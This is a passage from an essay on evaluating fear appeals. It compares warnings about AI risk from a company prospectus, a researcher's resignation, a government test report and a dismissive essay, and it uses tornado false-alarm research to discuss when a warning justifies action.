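- **Does the speaker state the uncertainty in both directions?** A careful speaker gives reasons why the danger might be smaller than it looks as well as reasons why it might be larger. "At least 10%, and perhaps far more" covers only one direction.
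- **Could the claim turn out wrong by a date?** If not, no future event can embarrass the speaker.
- **Does the remedy follow from the threat, or does it only benefit the speaker?** In 1964 a television commercial for President Lyndon Johnson showed a young girl dying in a nuclear explosion and, as Propaganda Critic describes it, proposed a vote for Johnson as the way to avoid this. The danger of nuclear war was real, but voters still had to decide whether Johnson would reduce it.
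- **Does the speaker mention rival remedies?** A doctor who sells an operation should tell patients if a cheap pill works as well.
- **Can an outsider check the claim?** This matters most when the speaker asks for trust instead of giving an argument.

To see how the questions work, suppose a security company called Wardstone sends its customers this letter: "AI-powered criminals can destroy your company overnight. Traditional defences are useless. Only Wardstone can keep you safe, and our discount ends on Friday." The table compares this invented letter with three real texts that describe dangers from AI and one that dismisses the danger of extinction.

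From Anthropic's prospectus, the table covers only the main sentence on existential risk, which begins "Concerns have been raised". The next text is the series of posts in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI companies will soon have superhuman systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. The other texts are the British AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos and Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.

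| Question | Wardstone's letter (invented) | Anthropic's prospectus | Coxon's posts | AI Security Institute's report | Andreessen's essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific threat? | No | Barely: existential risks from advanced AI | Partly: names abilities, but not how they would lead to extinction | Yes: attacks on small, weakly defended networks | Says AI will not turn on people; warns instead about China |
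| Uncertainty in both directions? | No | Says only that harm could happen | Says only that AI could kill everyone | Yes | No |
| Wrong by a date? | No: only the discount has a date | No | Partly: "by the end of the decade", but only as a possibility | Results are already in; its forecast of similar models has no date | No |
| Remedy follows from the threat? | Not shown, and Wardstone profits | Safeguards by developers, including Anthropic | Perhaps a temporary ban, which would earn Coxon nothing | Yes: basic security, with nothing to sell | Build AI fast, which benefits his firm |
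| Rival remedies? | Dismisses them all | None in that sentence | Presents a ban as one possible part of the answer | Several measures, from any supplier | Mentions strict rules, but rejects them |
| Can outsiders check? | No | Not the danger itself | Colleagues can confirm the fear, but not the danger | Yes, if they have access to the model | Not the forecast that AI will be safe |

The institute's report does best, and its treatment of uncertainty is a good example. The institute admitted that its simulated network was an easy target, so the test might overstate the danger from Mythos. The test might also understate it, because the institute expected the model to do better with more computing power. Mythos failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but the institute pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way, so the failure didn't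 show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

But the institute also had the easiest subject, because it was describing tests it had already run, whereas Coxon was writing about something that has never happened. A fairer comparison would be with other forecasts, including Andreessen's, which states no uncertainty. Coxon could still have done better, for example by naming a task that he expected AI to complete by the end of 2027 and would find worrying. His best-supported claim is about what people in AI companies believe. Several colleagues confirmed it, but their confirmation does little to show whether those beliefs are correct.

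Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic before his warning, and told Mills that he could no longer gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is evidence of sincerity, which none of the six questions measures directly. The prospectus, whose warnings help to protect the company from lawsuits, also does badly on these questions without selling fear. The questions are therefore better for finding uninformative warnings than bad motives.

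Andreessen's essay does almost as badly as Wardstone's letter, but a listener who applies the questions only to warnings will not notice.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Even a well-informed listener has to decide when a danger is likely enough to act on. She can make two mistakes. She can pay for protection that turns out to be unnecessary (a false alarm), or go without protection that she needed (a miss). If protection would prevent the whole loss, she should pay for it when:

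probability of the danger > cost of protection ÷ loss without protection

Under the cost-loss rule, people should protect themselves when the chance of harm is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose storm shutters cost a homeowner $500 to put up and a hurricane would do $20,000 of damage without them. She should put them up if the chance of a hurricane is above 2.5%. If the forecast gives a 10% chance each time, acting on ten warnings will cost her $5,000 and save her $20,000 on average. About nine of the ten warnings will be false alarms, but she will still have been right to act on all of them. If shutters prevented only half of the damage, the chance would have to be above 5% to justify putting them up.

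A long run of false alarms doesn't prove that a forecaster is exaggerating, but it matters who gains or loses from each kind of mistake. A shutter seller profits from a false alarm, so he may want to warn people at any probability above zero. A chip maker would lose sales if governments slowed AI down, so it may want them to wait for far more evidence than everyone else would require. Both can describe the danger accurately and still recommend the wrong threshold for action for their listeners.

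For extinction, the loss is so large that the rule recommends almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. This is the same difficulty as in Bostrom's story about Pascal and the mugger. But a precaution may also do great harm. A pause in AI development could delay cures for diseases, or let a less careful developer take the lead and make a catastrophe more likely. Walton's question about what else the action would cause is especially important for extinction warnings, because a listener who considers only the danger will accept almost any remedy.

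The rule also treats each warning separately, although false alarms may make people ignore the next one. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because forecasters issue many of them and record what happened. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. By this definition, 74% of its tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

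In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a fairly typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

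Forecasters could avoid some false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters had moved in this direction, and that Simmons saw some merit in it. His study with Sutter found that the effects of false alarms and warning time on casualties were about equal in size. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

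Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they could only infer that people had stopped responding to warnings. Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. A county's actual rate of false alarms helped predict whether people had protected themselves, but it did not predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. People also disagreed widely about what a false alarm was. This is understandable, since no official tells them that a warning was false, and someone who sees a violent storm without a tornado may think the warning was justified.

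But earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found that false alarms did not make people ignore later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that actual false-alarm rates did not predict whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because cautious people pay more attention to warnings and so notice more of the false ones. The evidence is too mixed to say how much harm a false alarm does, but forecasters would be unwise to assume that it does none.

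Warnings about AI could suffer more from this problem than tornado warnings do. People in Oklahoma hear many false alarms, but they also see tornadoes, whereas nobody who warns of human extinction can point to an earlier one. Narrower warnings, such as those about hacking, can gain or lose credibility much faster, but people can still argue about what counts as a false alarm, as they do about GPT-2.

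### Where the questions fail

A skilled persuader can also learn to satisfy the six questions. Wardstone could write a new letter saying that between 2% and 6% of companies like the customer's will suffer a certain kind of attack before next December, that free software updates would prevent some of these attacks, and that a named laboratory found its product stopped 80% of the rest. This letter would do well on every question, but it could still mislead if Wardstone had paid for ten laboratory tests and mentioned only the best one. Customers could at least investigate the claim by asking the laboratory about the other nine.

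People can also use standards like these mainly against their opponents. Judith Curry, who runs a blog on climate science, welcomed the rules published in Nature as an antidote to what she called "Covid-19 and global warming propaganda". The rules are meant for everyone, but most of us more easily notice missing uncertainty in a message we dislike.

An honest person who is frightened, however, may do badly on the questions. Someone who smells smoke in a theatre doesn't give a range of probabilities before shouting. Cummings (2012) argues in *Scaring The Public* that fear can be a useful shortcut because people are bad at reasoning about statistics and tend to think that disasters happen to others. One of her examples is an American video from 1988 that follows Hugh McCabe, a teacher and football coach with lung cancer, until his funeral. The video would do badly as a report on the evidence,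 but its advice is excellent, and it may persuade a smoker who has ignored the statistics for years.

The shortcut is safe in this case only because scientists had already established that smoking causes lung cancer. An equally moving film about a child with autism could persuade parents to refuse a vaccine. For AI, researchers still disagree about the danger and even more about the remedy, so a vivid story is a poor substitute for evidence. But dismissing Coxon because he wrote angrily would also be a mistake. A listener can treat an emotional warning as a reason to look for better evidence.

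Innocenti (2007), in *Evaluating Fear Appeals*, objects to Walton's method because it reduces a speech to premises and a conclusion. Her example is Patrick Henry, a hero of the American Revolution who urged Virginia in 1788 not to ratify the new Constitution, which he called "horribly frightful". Henry staked his reputation on his fears, since later generations could judge whether he was right. He also used fear to ask for a longer debate, whereas Wardstone's discount ends on Friday. Innocenti therefore thinks that an appeal to fear can encourage people to think carefully.

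Her argument suggests asking whether the speaker wants listeners to have more time or less. But extra time can serve the speaker too, as it did for Henry's side, which lacked the votes to win when the debate began and needed time to change people's minds. And a speaker's reputation is a good guarantee only if people may find out that he was wrong while he still cares about his reputation, so someone who predicts a disaster "eventually" risks very little.

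Calm wording can mislead as much as frightening wording. The cigarette makers and DuPont both sounded reasonable when they asked for more research. A listener who judged these companies by their tone would have thought them more responsible than the scientists who raised the alarm. Likewise, the mild sentence in Anthropic's prospectus may be a less accurate guide to what the company's leaders believe than Amodei's blunt estimate.
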